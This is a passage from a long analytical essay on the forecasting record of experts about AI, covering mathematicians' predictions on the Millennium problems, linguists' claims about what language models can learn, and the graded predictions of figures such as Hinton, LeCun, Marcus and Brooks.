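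The two-year rule made low odds for 2027 reasonable, and the experts' 10% was too high for the question as worded. Some of them may have overlooked the rule and estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the problems by then, in which case 10% was much too low.

Neither of the 2026 proofs can count by the end of 2027. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute will not validate OpenAI's solution for at least two years, and will consider whether it depends crucially on earlier findings. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted related results obtained with Alpöge, which built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. The panel's five specialists might therefore decide that people would soon have solved Navier-Stokes without OpenAI. The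 Riemann hypothesis is a stronger case for AI, because no human proof was close to completion. One mathematician had a 940-page draft but said it was far from ready.

If one of the proofs satisfies all the conditions by the end of 2030, the answers for the three dates will be no, yes and yes. The median expert's Brier score will then be 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, while Mayland's will be 0.13. But the only Millennium prize so far came more than seven years after the solution appeared. A similar delay would make the answers no, no and yes, and both would score 0.07. The same proof could therefore make Mayland look like the better forecaster or leave the two tied, depending on how quickly a committee works.

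### Base rates

Many of the panellists who gave low probabilities explained that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. Relying on the historical frequency failed badly this time, although it is usually good practice to start from it, and in the 2022 tournament a rule that predicted no change did at least as well as a typical expert. At the historical rate, the chance that two or more of the six remaining problems would be solved between the survey and the Riemann proof was about one in a thousand. In a list of 100 notable conjectures, about one should be resolved every year and a half, but djbinder counted 32 in six months.

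The historical rate measures how fast human mathematicians solve problems, so it could predict the future only if AI added little, which was the point in dispute. The forecasters who gave high probabilities mostly ignored this rate or argued that AI had changed the situation, and they pointed to gold medals at the Olympiad and rising scores on FrontierMath. One mathematician on the panel answered that Olympiad problems take gifted pupils an afternoon and need only known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a career. This was correct, but it didn't establish how long AI would take to progress from Olympiad problems to Millennium problems.

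Experienced forecasters made the same mistake much later. Just before the announcement, Metaculus users expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026. Claude gave a 0.05% chance when Peter Wildeford asked it about a 40-day window.

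### Creativity

Other sceptics on the panel argued that the Millennium problems need "deep conceptual breakthroughs" that AI could not make. One specialist accepted that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but thought those results would be "very easy for top working mathematicians".

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens calls one of OpenAI's October results something he had thought was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer says OpenAI's model used a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative". The sceptical specialist was partly right, because the model was applying a known technique, but Sauer, who knew that technique well, was stunned by where it had worked.

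Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, which might take less insight than a general proof, so AI did not succeed mainly by searching for them. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of the results people had produced over the previous decade.

The sceptics argued that these problems required creativity and that AI had none. They can keep either claim if they give up the other, for example by saying that the Navier-Stokes problem needed less creativity than everyone thought. They could also say that a human supplied the creative part. A reader of Computational Complexity argued that the hardest part of research is knowing which path to explore, and that people had already found the path for Navier-Stokes. Alpöge's early guidance also fits this view.

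It fits the October results less well. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of guidance with those results, most of which came from a single prompt. People had chosen the problems, and the model drew on their published work, as mathematicians do. But a prompt that only states the problem leaves the model to choose its approach. Anyone who still thinks that AI lacks mathematical creativity should name a problem that requires such creativity before AI attempts the problem.

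### Current methods

A third group of sceptics thought that language models could never do this kind of work. Several said that AI would need "entirely new architectures", and some suggested neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with formal logic. Most of those who gave high probabilities expected improved versions of existing models to be enough, especially with human collaborators and tools such as Lean.

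The Riemann proof came from a language model, a mathematician and Lean, almost exactly as the optimists had described. They deserve the credit, because Lean has existed since 2013 and they had named this combination as a reason to expect success without a new architecture. For the same reasons, the sceptics would not be right even if someone called a language model that writes Lean code "neurosymbolic".

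The optimists had also stressed that mathematics is verifiable. If a program can check proofs, an AI system can make many attempts and discard the failures. Mathematicians' mistakes about AI in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that sceptics are wrong about AI in subjects without such a check, such as legal advice.

One specialist's prediction is still untested. It concerns P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which is whether a computer that can quickly check the answer to a problem can always find an answer quickly too. Fortnow did not expect a solution "anytime soon", and said in September that a proof would have to be surprising because the usual tools won't work. In the week after the Riemann proof, the chance of a solution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% on prediction markets. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. Fortnow's view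 comes with a mathematical reason and the market price does not, but sceptics gave similar reasons about Navier-Stokes in 2025. The market's forecast, unlike Fortnow's, has a date, so anyone will be able to score it by January 2028.

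## Linguists' claims about what language models cannot learn, and the experiments that tested them

Mathematicians who said that AI was years away from solving the Millennium problems were forecasting a technology outside their field. Claims about what a language model can learn about grammar or meaning are closer to linguists' expertise, because testing a model for either requires defining it first. Two such claims have been especially influential, one by Noam Chomsky and two co-authors in 2023 and the other by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in 2020.

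### "Equal facility"

Chomsky's theory of language starts from how quickly children master a complicated grammar after hearing fairly little speech. He concluded that they are born with a "universal grammar", which guides them towards certain kinds of language and prevents them from learning others. The linguist Tim Hunter told Quanta Magazine (2025) that anyone who thinks humans are hardwired to learn some things must also think they are hardwired not to learn others. According to *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), an impossible language is usually defined as one whose rules depend on a word's position in the sentence, such as a rule that "not" must always be the fourth word.

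In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a *New York Times* essay, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) used this idea to criticize language models. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility", which, if true, would make them poor models of the human mind. Chomsky and Roberts were professors of linguistics, and a report in Fortune (2023) called Chomsky "among the most influential contemporary linguists and philosophers". But the essay offered thin evidence, linking to only one experiment. In it, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers had trained recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind ChatGPT, on unnatural text such as reversed sentences.

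Chomsky and his co-authors also thought such programs might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that John is too stubborn for anyone to talk to him. A program might take it to mean that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. The essay prints a conversation in which Watumull asked ChatGPT about the ethics of transforming Mars, but it does not report that anyone asked ChatGPT about this sentence. Today's chatbots read the sentence correctly, as anyone can check, but this is now weak evidence against the claim because the essay is famous and the models' training data probably included its explanation.

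*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) reports a better test, using a stranger sentence that other critics had devised. The question is whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" is both a noun for a kind of alien and a verb meaning "to please". Futrell and Mahowald, who study language for a living, weren't sure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics had intended. It added that the analysis would change if "glart" assigned its subject and object the other way round, as the Spanish "me gusta" does compared with "I like". One prompt can't show how reliable a model is, and Futrell and Mahowald don't generally recommend the method. But Chomsky and colleagues had claimed without qualification that these programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax", and one good explanation is a counterexample.

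They also predicted that machine learning's predictions would "always be superficial and dubious", because such systems do not explain anything. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are hard to describe that way. A defender could reply that a model can write a correct proof without understanding it, but that reply turns the prediction into a conceptual claim.

### Building impossible languages

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the "equal facility" claim directly in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They started with BabyLM, a collection of English text designed to resemble the language a child encounters, and created each new language by rewriting every sentence according to an unnatural rule. The rules mostly rearrange tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. For example, "bookshelf" is split into "books", "he" and "lf". The table shows five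 of the languages.

| Language | Rule | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Even-odd | Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
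| Partial reversal | Everything after a randomly placed marker R runs backwards | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Word hop | The verb loses its ending, and a marker (S for singular, P for plural) appears four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

Each group of languages had a control that was English or very close to it. The control for word hop, for example, puts the marker right after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf." Kallini and her colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model design from 2019, from scratch five times on each language, each time with a different random starting point, and tested the trained models on 10,000 sentences.

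They measured learning by perplexity. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*]

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles. Shuffling tokens only within small groups raised perplexity less, and the reversed languages had perplexities much closer to their control's. The differences among the hop languages were very small, so Kallini and colleagues looked at those more closely. The models learned to predict the marker four words after the verb, but less confidently than when it came straight after the verb.

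Finally, they replaced parts of a model's internal activity on a singular sentence with the activity from its plural version, to see which parts controlled the choice between S and P. The models used the same method for the natural and unnatural rules, but they learned the natural one sooner.

If "equal facility" is taken literally, these results refute the claim for GPT-2 small. The random shuffle is weak evidence, because no learner can predict a random order, so even a perfect one would do worse on it than on English. The fixed shuffle is better evidence because anyone who knows the rule can undo it. A shuffled sentence therefore contains exactly as much information as the original, and a perfect learner would have the same perplexity on both. GPT-2 had higher perplexity on the shuffled sentences, so they must have been harder for it to learn.

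### Counting words and grouping them

Hunter (2024) objected in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* that the experiment did not test the contrast linguists care about. English speakers turn "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" by moving the third word to the front. In "The dog in the corner will bark", they move the sixth word. In "The dog that will chase the cat will bark", they move the eighth and leave an earlier "will" where it is. The rule depends on constituents, which are groups of words that act as a unit, such as "the dog in the corner", so no rule based on counting words picks the right one every time.

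Linguists have found many rules in human languages that link separated words through constituents, but none that link them only by counting words, so a fair test would compare these two kinds of rule. But word hop puts the marker four words from the verb, while its control puts the marker right next to the verb. A model that had trouble with any separated pair of words, whatever the rule, would produce the same result.

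Hunter suggested comparing word hop with a language that puts the marker after the verb's direct object. "He cleans the bookshelf with glee" would then become "He clean the bookshelf S with glee" instead of word hop's "He clean the bookshelf with glee S". This comparison also has difficulties, because linguists disagree about the structure of some sentences.

Hunter didn't predict how a model would do on this test, and argued only that the published experiments left the matter open. Kallini and her co-author Christopher Potts seem to have accepted much of this argument. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), they ask what class of models would show the difference between the two kinds of rule. Hunter's objection means that the experiment provides no evidence that models share the human preference for constituents over counting.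 The results still contradict "equal facility", since the fixed shuffles were harder than English.

### Other languages and larger models

Later experiments gave conflicting results, partly because they measured different things. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), by Imry Ziv and colleagues, applied Kallini's method to eight more languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. In most cases GPT-2's results did not separate the real languages from the impossible ones, according to a summary in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026), by McInnerney, Storks and colleagues. They also summarise *Anything Goes?* (2025), in which a language was mostly easier for models than impossible versions of that language. But some real languages were harder for the models than impossible versions of others, and the models did not favour real word orders over implausible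 ones.

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a small experiment that found a large advantage for English. GPT-2's final loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was 0.83 on English and 1.81 on reversed text. The gap is far larger than the one Kallini's team found for reversal, and the researchers trained only one model per language, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

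Separating how fast a model learns from how well it eventually performs resolves some of the disagreement. McInnerney and colleagues built artificial languages in which the *k* tokens immediately before a token give no information about it, so a model has to look further back. For every *k* from 1 to 8, GPT-2 ended up within 1% of the best possible score, but it took longer as *k* increased. "Equal facility" therefore described its final performance but not its learning speed. The languages were very simple, with only six symbols, so the results may differ for human grammar.

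Model size also affects the results. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained larger models on Kallini's languages. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on an impossible language than on the matching control.

| Language | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
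| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Even-odd | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Partial reversal | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Word hop | 33% | 13% | 1% |

Word hop is the language that best matches what linguists mean by "impossible", and the largest model handled it almost as well as the control. Chomsky's claim is therefore closer to the truth for large models than for the small one Kallini's team tested. However, Llama and Qwen had already learned English from trillions of tokens of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained them further. A person fluent in English might also learn to add a marker four words after each verb. The experiment shows that large models can master such a rule, but not that they would learn it as easily as English from scratch.

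### Can people learn impossible languages?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), whose earlier experiment the Chomsky essay had linked to, defend the essay's argument without insisting that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, they argue that the languages hardest for GPT-2 to learn were hard for uninteresting reasons. The random shuffle has no order to learn, and the fixed shuffle is in effect a different random language for each sentence length. They add that, by a theorem in learning theory, any method that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others, so failure on some impossible languages is unremarkable. They think the models' success on others, such as partly reversed English, rules them out as models of human learning. They also point out that the models need many orders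 of magnitude more language than a child hears.

The last point is strong and does not depend on any impossible language. The theorem helps them less, because it guarantees only that a model will fail somewhere, while the dispute is over whether it fails on the same languages as people. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every impossible language in Kallini's experiment was harder to learn than English, even if only slightly. They also argue that a model can be informative about how people learn even if it can learn more than human languages. Both disclose that they are co-authors of Kallini's paper, so each side is defending its own experiment.

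Both sides cite the same study of people. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught adults some real Italian and some "impossible" Italian with rules based on counting words. Futrell and Mahowald stress that the participants learned the impossible version about as accurately and quickly as the real one. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), which defends Chomsky's position, cites the study as evidence that the brain distinguishes the two. It also describes research in which only impossible languages inhibited a brain network involving Broca's area, a region important for language.

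Both readings could be right. Hunter allows that people may learn a simple counting rule in a laboratory using mental abilities other than the language faculty. If so, test scores alone would be a poor way to compare people with models. If the important difference is in how a learner solves the problem, Kallini's results give some support to Chomsky's side, since GPT-2 solved the natural and unnatural rules in the same way. The participants' age may matter too. *A promise of LLMs*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's work, notes that adults, like language models, often lack the childlike tendency to make language more regular. Chomsky's theory is mainly about children, but researchers can't test it by raising a child on an impossible language.

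Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist who thinks modern language models refute Chomsky's approach, has complained that linguists often appeal to impossible languages without evidence that those languages are impossible. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) agrees with him on this, although it criticizes language models and Kallini's work. It argues that there is still no solid theory of what human grammar rules out, and that Kallini's ranking of languages from less to more impossible is therefore arbitrary. In *A reply to Moro et alia's claim*, the linguist Stela Manova points out that two articles by Chomsky's allies asserted that language models can produce impossible languages but did not name a model that had done so.

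Futrell and Mahowald take a more moderate position than Piantadosi. They think language models do not replace linguistic theory, which they still consider the best description of what speakers know. But they do not accept that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings, since children learn from streams of sound and come to know much more than sounds. They think people may well have inborn biases that help them learn language, but that these could be weaker and more general than Chomsky supposed.

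### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020) made a claim about meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), whereas Chomsky's claim was mostly about grammar. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, *Climbing towards NLU* won the award for best paper on that year's theme at a leading computational linguistics conference.

In the paper's main thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well, and when A describes a new coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick"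 with anything in the world.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. Speakers usually communicate about things outside language, so Bender and Koller argue that a system that sees only expressions has nothing from which to learn *i*, however much text it reads. Given these definitions, the argument is largely conceptual. Even good machine translation by a system trained only on text might not count against it, because they say this could mean that accurate translation does not require understanding.

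Bender and Koller also made testable predictions. They asked GPT-2 for help with the bear, and its suggestions included punching the bear with a stick and "run faster to the store". They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five in four attempts and gave no number in the other. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

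The arithmetic prediction failed almost at once. A few weeks before the conference, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a much larger model trained on the same kind of prediction task. In the company's tests, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time when the prompt included worked examples. It was still erratic on slightly harder problems. In one user's conversation, it solved *x* + 2 = 5 but gave 4 as the solution to 2*x* + 6 = 10.

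Bender and Koller's claim could be defended by saying that GPT-3 saw more than form, because sums on the internet come with their answers. But this defence could leave the claim applying to almost no model that anyone has built. Bender and Koller accept a similar argument for computer code. They had argued that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn to run them, and colleagues pointed out that public code includes tests listing the output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agreed that a suitably equipped learner could get some meaning from those tests, and called this partial grounding. Ordinary text is full of such material too, including sums with answers and questions with replies. If all of it counts as grounding, no model trained on the internet has learned from form alone.

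Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but this does not refute the octopus argument, because companies train them on pictures, people's ratings of their answers and tasks with checkable results as well as text. Bender and Koller said explicitly that a system might learn some meaning from data that goes beyond form. This is the best defence of their paper, but it also means that the octopus argument cannot show that today's chatbots understand nothing. Bender's claim that there is no convincing sign of thought in current systems needs a separate argument.

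Bender and Koller were right to warn, as a practical matter, that high scores on tests of understanding did not show understanding. Language models of the time often did well on these tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. For instance, a model called BERT scored impressively on a test of reasoning about arguments, but did no better than chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions to remove those patterns.

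### Which linguist to believe

A reader in March 2023 who judged claims by the speaker's eminence would have believed Chomsky's claim that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily. That claim failed its first direct test within a year, at least for a small model. Chomsky's side still has a good case that language models learn differently from children, since they need far more text and the largest ones can master counting rules that no known human language uses. These differences matter a great deal to someone who wants a theory of the human mind, but they don't make a chatbot worse at English.

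A degree in linguistics would not have shown which side was right, because both sides included trained linguists. The claims also required expertise in linguistics, to work out which languages ought to be impossible, and in machine learning, to run experiments on what a network learns. Chomsky and his co-authors cited only one such experiment, on an older kind of network. Bender and Koller tested a then-current model, but they were wrong to extend its failure at arithmetic to every pure language model.

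Hunter's objection has held up better than either of the famous claims. Hunter was judging what a particular comparison could show, which a linguist is well placed to do, and made no prediction about what models would learn. Kallini's team also included linguists, so linguistic training did not guarantee noticing the problem, but someone who knew nothing about constituents probably could not have found it. In this dispute, linguists' training was more useful for designing and criticising tests than for predicting the results. These are only a few claims, chosen because they were famous, so they can't show how often linguists are right about AI.

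## Track records of individual AI critics and enthusiasts

People have collected and graded the claims of only a few commentators on AI. For most famous speakers, we have just a remark or two that their opponents like to quote. Such remarks are poor evidence of anyone's error rate, but they can show what kind of claim an expert gets wrong and how the expert responds afterwards.

### Simon and Dreyfus

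Herbert Simon was a founder of AI who later won the Turing Award and the Nobel prize in economics. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after that deadline. Simon's best-known forecast, in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), was that "machines will be capable, within twenty years," of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 no machine could clean a hotel room or follow an ordinary conversation.

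Simon knew the technology first-hand. He had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, and he may have assumed that if a computer could do that, it would soon do easier things too. But many things that people find easy, such as recognising a cup, turned out to be much harder for computers than logic.

Also in 1965, Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He argued that AI's methods had worked on simple problems but would stall on harder ones, and he compared the field's claims of progress to someone climbing a tree and reporting progress toward the moon. He was right about the pace of AI for decades, and he did much better than the Dartmouth scientists in Armstrong and colleagues' comparison.

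Dreyfus did worse on chess. He had written that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him. He complained that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting that none would ever play well. That was a fair defence of what he wrote, but he had also argued that strong players focus on promising moves instead of searching through the possibilities, and that programs able only to search could not progress further. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by searching, at about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus replied that chess is a closed world of fixed rules, unlike everyday life.

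Dreyfus also had an advantage in any comparison with Simon because he seldom gave dates. Simon's forecast failed in 1985, but no particular year could refute Dreyfus's view that current methods would not lead to intelligence. Dreyfus mainly criticized programs that follow explicit rules, and language models do not work that way. His arguments would have been a good guide to the AI of 1985 but a poor one to the chatbots of 2025.

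### Hinton on radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

In 2025, hospitals were short of radiologists, and American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology. That May, the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

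Hinton's prediction about image analysis, which is close to his own field, was premature but not foolish. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. But radiologists were still involved. They also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and cheaper readings may lead doctors to order more scans. Hinton had no special knowledge of these factors, though his advice about training depended on them.

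Following Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would have worsened the radiologist shortage, since an American who started medical school that year could have qualified as a radiologist in about 2025. Articles about the remark now often call Hinton a Nobel laureate, but he won both the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize after making it.

### LeCun and the moving table

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made his best-known mistake in the opposite direction, by underestimating AI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, he argued that text alone could not teach a machine how the physical world works. His example was that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

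OpenAI's GPT-4 came out 14 months later and answered such questions easily. Nearly all its training text dated from before September 2021, so it is very unlikely to have learned the answer from the interview. GPT-4 also accepts pictures, which makes it an imperfect test of what a model can learn from text alone, but earlier models trained only on text could handle the example too.

LeCun still thinks language models lack common sense. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by a Google executive, he says that companies train models on the common questions, but that there are always many rarer ones on which a system that seemed smart "suddenly looks totally stupid". That may be true, but it differs from his 2022 claim that the necessary information was missing from all text, however much of it a model was trained on.

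LeCun also admits he was surprised that the great success of self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data, came from text. He had expected it to come from video. He was still right about the method itself, which he had promoted for years when many of his colleagues weren't interested in it.

LeCun's longer-range claims are still unresolved. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he thinks this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs". It may be hard to tell whether he is right, because he does not count a system that produces many answers and selects the best as a "pure" LLM. If such a system reached human level, he could say that selecting among answers was one of the breakthroughs.

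LeCun also expects AI to remain a tool for scientists "for a long time", with people deciding what it should work on, though he said that in some domains it might run unaided for a long time and find something meaningful. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 are consistent with his view, since people chose the problems even though the model did most of the remaining work.

### Marcus's lists of failures

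Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. ChatGPT appeared eight months later and GPT-4 four months after that, both built with deep learning. Marcus has replied that he meant only that making networks larger would not make them reliable.

The narrower claim has proved more accurate. In December 2022, before he could have tested GPT-4, Marcus predicted that it would still make things up and reason unreliably. OpenAI acknowledged both faults in its technical report when it released the model the following March.

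Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander have argued about what language models' mistakes prove. In June 2022, Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that newer models no longer made most of the mistakes on Marcus's earlier lists. Marcus agreed that the models were improving but saw no reason to think they had gained "cognitive models of the world". He offered to bet that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it.

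Alexander declined because he expected the same thing. But he disagreed that GPT-3's remaining mistakes showed that improvement would stop short of human level, since GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and made fewer mistakes. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, and asked whether the child lacked a model of the world too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*, Marcus objected to the claim that he thought GPT's performance "proves" its whole approach wrong.

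Alexander ended by giving a 97% chance that by 2030 a language model would be significantly better than those of 2022 by Marcus's own admission, and a 66% chance that one would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He gave only a 40% chance that human-level AI would arrive without another paradigm change. On any ordinary reading, the models have already improved as much as the first forecast requires. With the 40% forecast, he was less confident than the strongest enthusiasts, and one outcome would not be enough to judge him.

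In February 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, complained that Marcus was now saying AI could not do things it had already learned to do. Marcus had asked the free version of ChatGPT, whose model was nine months old, for a table of American states with their populations, areas and incomes. He found states missing and wrote about AGI as an example of "the madness of crowds". Todd put the same questions to o1, a newer model that cost $20 a month, and it did not make the mistakes Marcus had found.

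Marcus's observation was accurate about the product most people were using, but as a statement about AI it had become out of date within a few months. Todd agreed with Marcus that AI agents did not yet work well, and also expected o1's tables to contain some errors.

### The 2,218 claims

In March 2026, davegoldblatt, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, published a much larger count, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. It covered 2,218 claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT analysed the posts and graded the claims against the evidence as of 2 March. Among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he was most accurate when he pointed to a specific technical fault.

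In a discussion on the news site frontpage, davegoldblatt reported that the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucination, the tendency of language models to generate false information, and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble. Claims that deep learning was hitting a wall fared worst, and Marcus made them increasingly often as the evidence against them grew.

The bubble figure depends heavily on the grading date. In November 2026, after a sharp fall in share prices, Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped". If it has, a grader could change many of those claims from wrong to right, although an investor who sold everything at the first warning would have missed years of gains.

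The grading also has problems. No human verified the verdicts, and Claude recorded its grades without reasons or sources. For example, it marked as supported a claim that Tesla's use of names such as "Autopilot" might cause deaths. When a reader asked why, davegoldblatt pointed to official crash investigations, but nothing in the dataset shows that Claude relied on them. Language models may also be poor judges of claims about the faults of language models. They could be too lenient, or they could repeat what critics have written, and nobody has measured which.

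Another model might have graded Marcus's claims differently. *Beyond Benchmarks* compared how five leading models rated 1,000 claims that users had sent to a fact-checking service, using five verdicts ranging from true to false. At least two models gave different verdicts on 63% of the claims. Some of these disagreements may be only between neighbouring verdicts, but even those matter here, because Marcus's 57% score depends on which claims were graded "supported" rather than "mixed".

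Readers also found that many of the supported claims were trivial, such as the claim that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Others were conceptual and could not be tested, such as the claim that Google's chatbot LaMDA was not sentient. In reply to the criticism about missing evidence, davegoldblatt conceded that the dataset was closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict". The dataset is still useful for comparing topics, since the same graders judged the claims about hallucinations and those about bubbles. It is much less useful for judging how reliable Marcus is overall.

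### People who grade themselves

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, published a long list of predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. Brooks expected driverless cars to spread much more slowly than their makers predicted, and he was right. In April 2019, for example, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". Tesla began a small robotaxi service in one city in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

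Many of Brooks's predictions state only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they can fail only if it happens before then. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every invention would have a perfect record until one arrived before that year. A fair grader would therefore also check how close the predicted dates were to the events.

Some of Brooks's predictions also have a latest date. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that the idea would already be in published papers. He later counted large language models as a success. He was right about the timing and the published papers, but language models are a form of deep learning, so a stricter grader could say that the thing he predicted has not arrived.

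Readers of Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) raised the same concern about driverless taxis. One complained that his criteria were so vague that probably nothing the taxi company Waymo did would meet them. Another wanted him to put his forecasts on an independent site such as Metaculus. Even so, Brooks wrote down his predictions, dated them and reviewed them every year, which few other critics or enthusiasts have done.

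The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, grades its own forecasts. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Its success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. The 23 admitted misses make this record more believable than most, but the forecasters also chose the questions, so they could have raised their score by predicting events that were already likely.

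Other people have been more generous to themselves. *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, by the computer security writer Daniel Miessler, originally used ten grades, seven of which were kinds of "right". After readers noticed this, Miessler published a new version with five grades.

### Bets

People who bet on a claim have to agree on the terms beforehand. In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, the economist who had criticised Tetlock's questions, gave ChatGPT a midterm exam from his labour economics course, and it got a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. Two months after the bet, GPT-4 took the same midterm and got an A.

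Caplan had never lost a public bet when he bet against AI doing well on his economics exam, and the bet had six years to run. He later wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades, and that GPT-4 was the wolf. As a professor of economics, he knew how hard the exam was, and he had seen how badly ChatGPT did on it. But he misjudged how fast the models would improve, as the mathematicians did with their own problems.

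His earlier wins were a poor guide to this bet. Most were about politics and economics, and he could choose which bets to accept, so they show that he was good at finding people who were wrong about those subjects.

People can still dispute the result of a bet after agreeing on its terms. In 2022 Alexander bet a reader that by June 2025 an image generator could draw at least three of five complicated scenes, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Three months later he prematurely announced that he had won. Readers looked closely at the pictures and disagreed, and he withdrew the claim. He won the bet in 2025 with pictures from a newer model.

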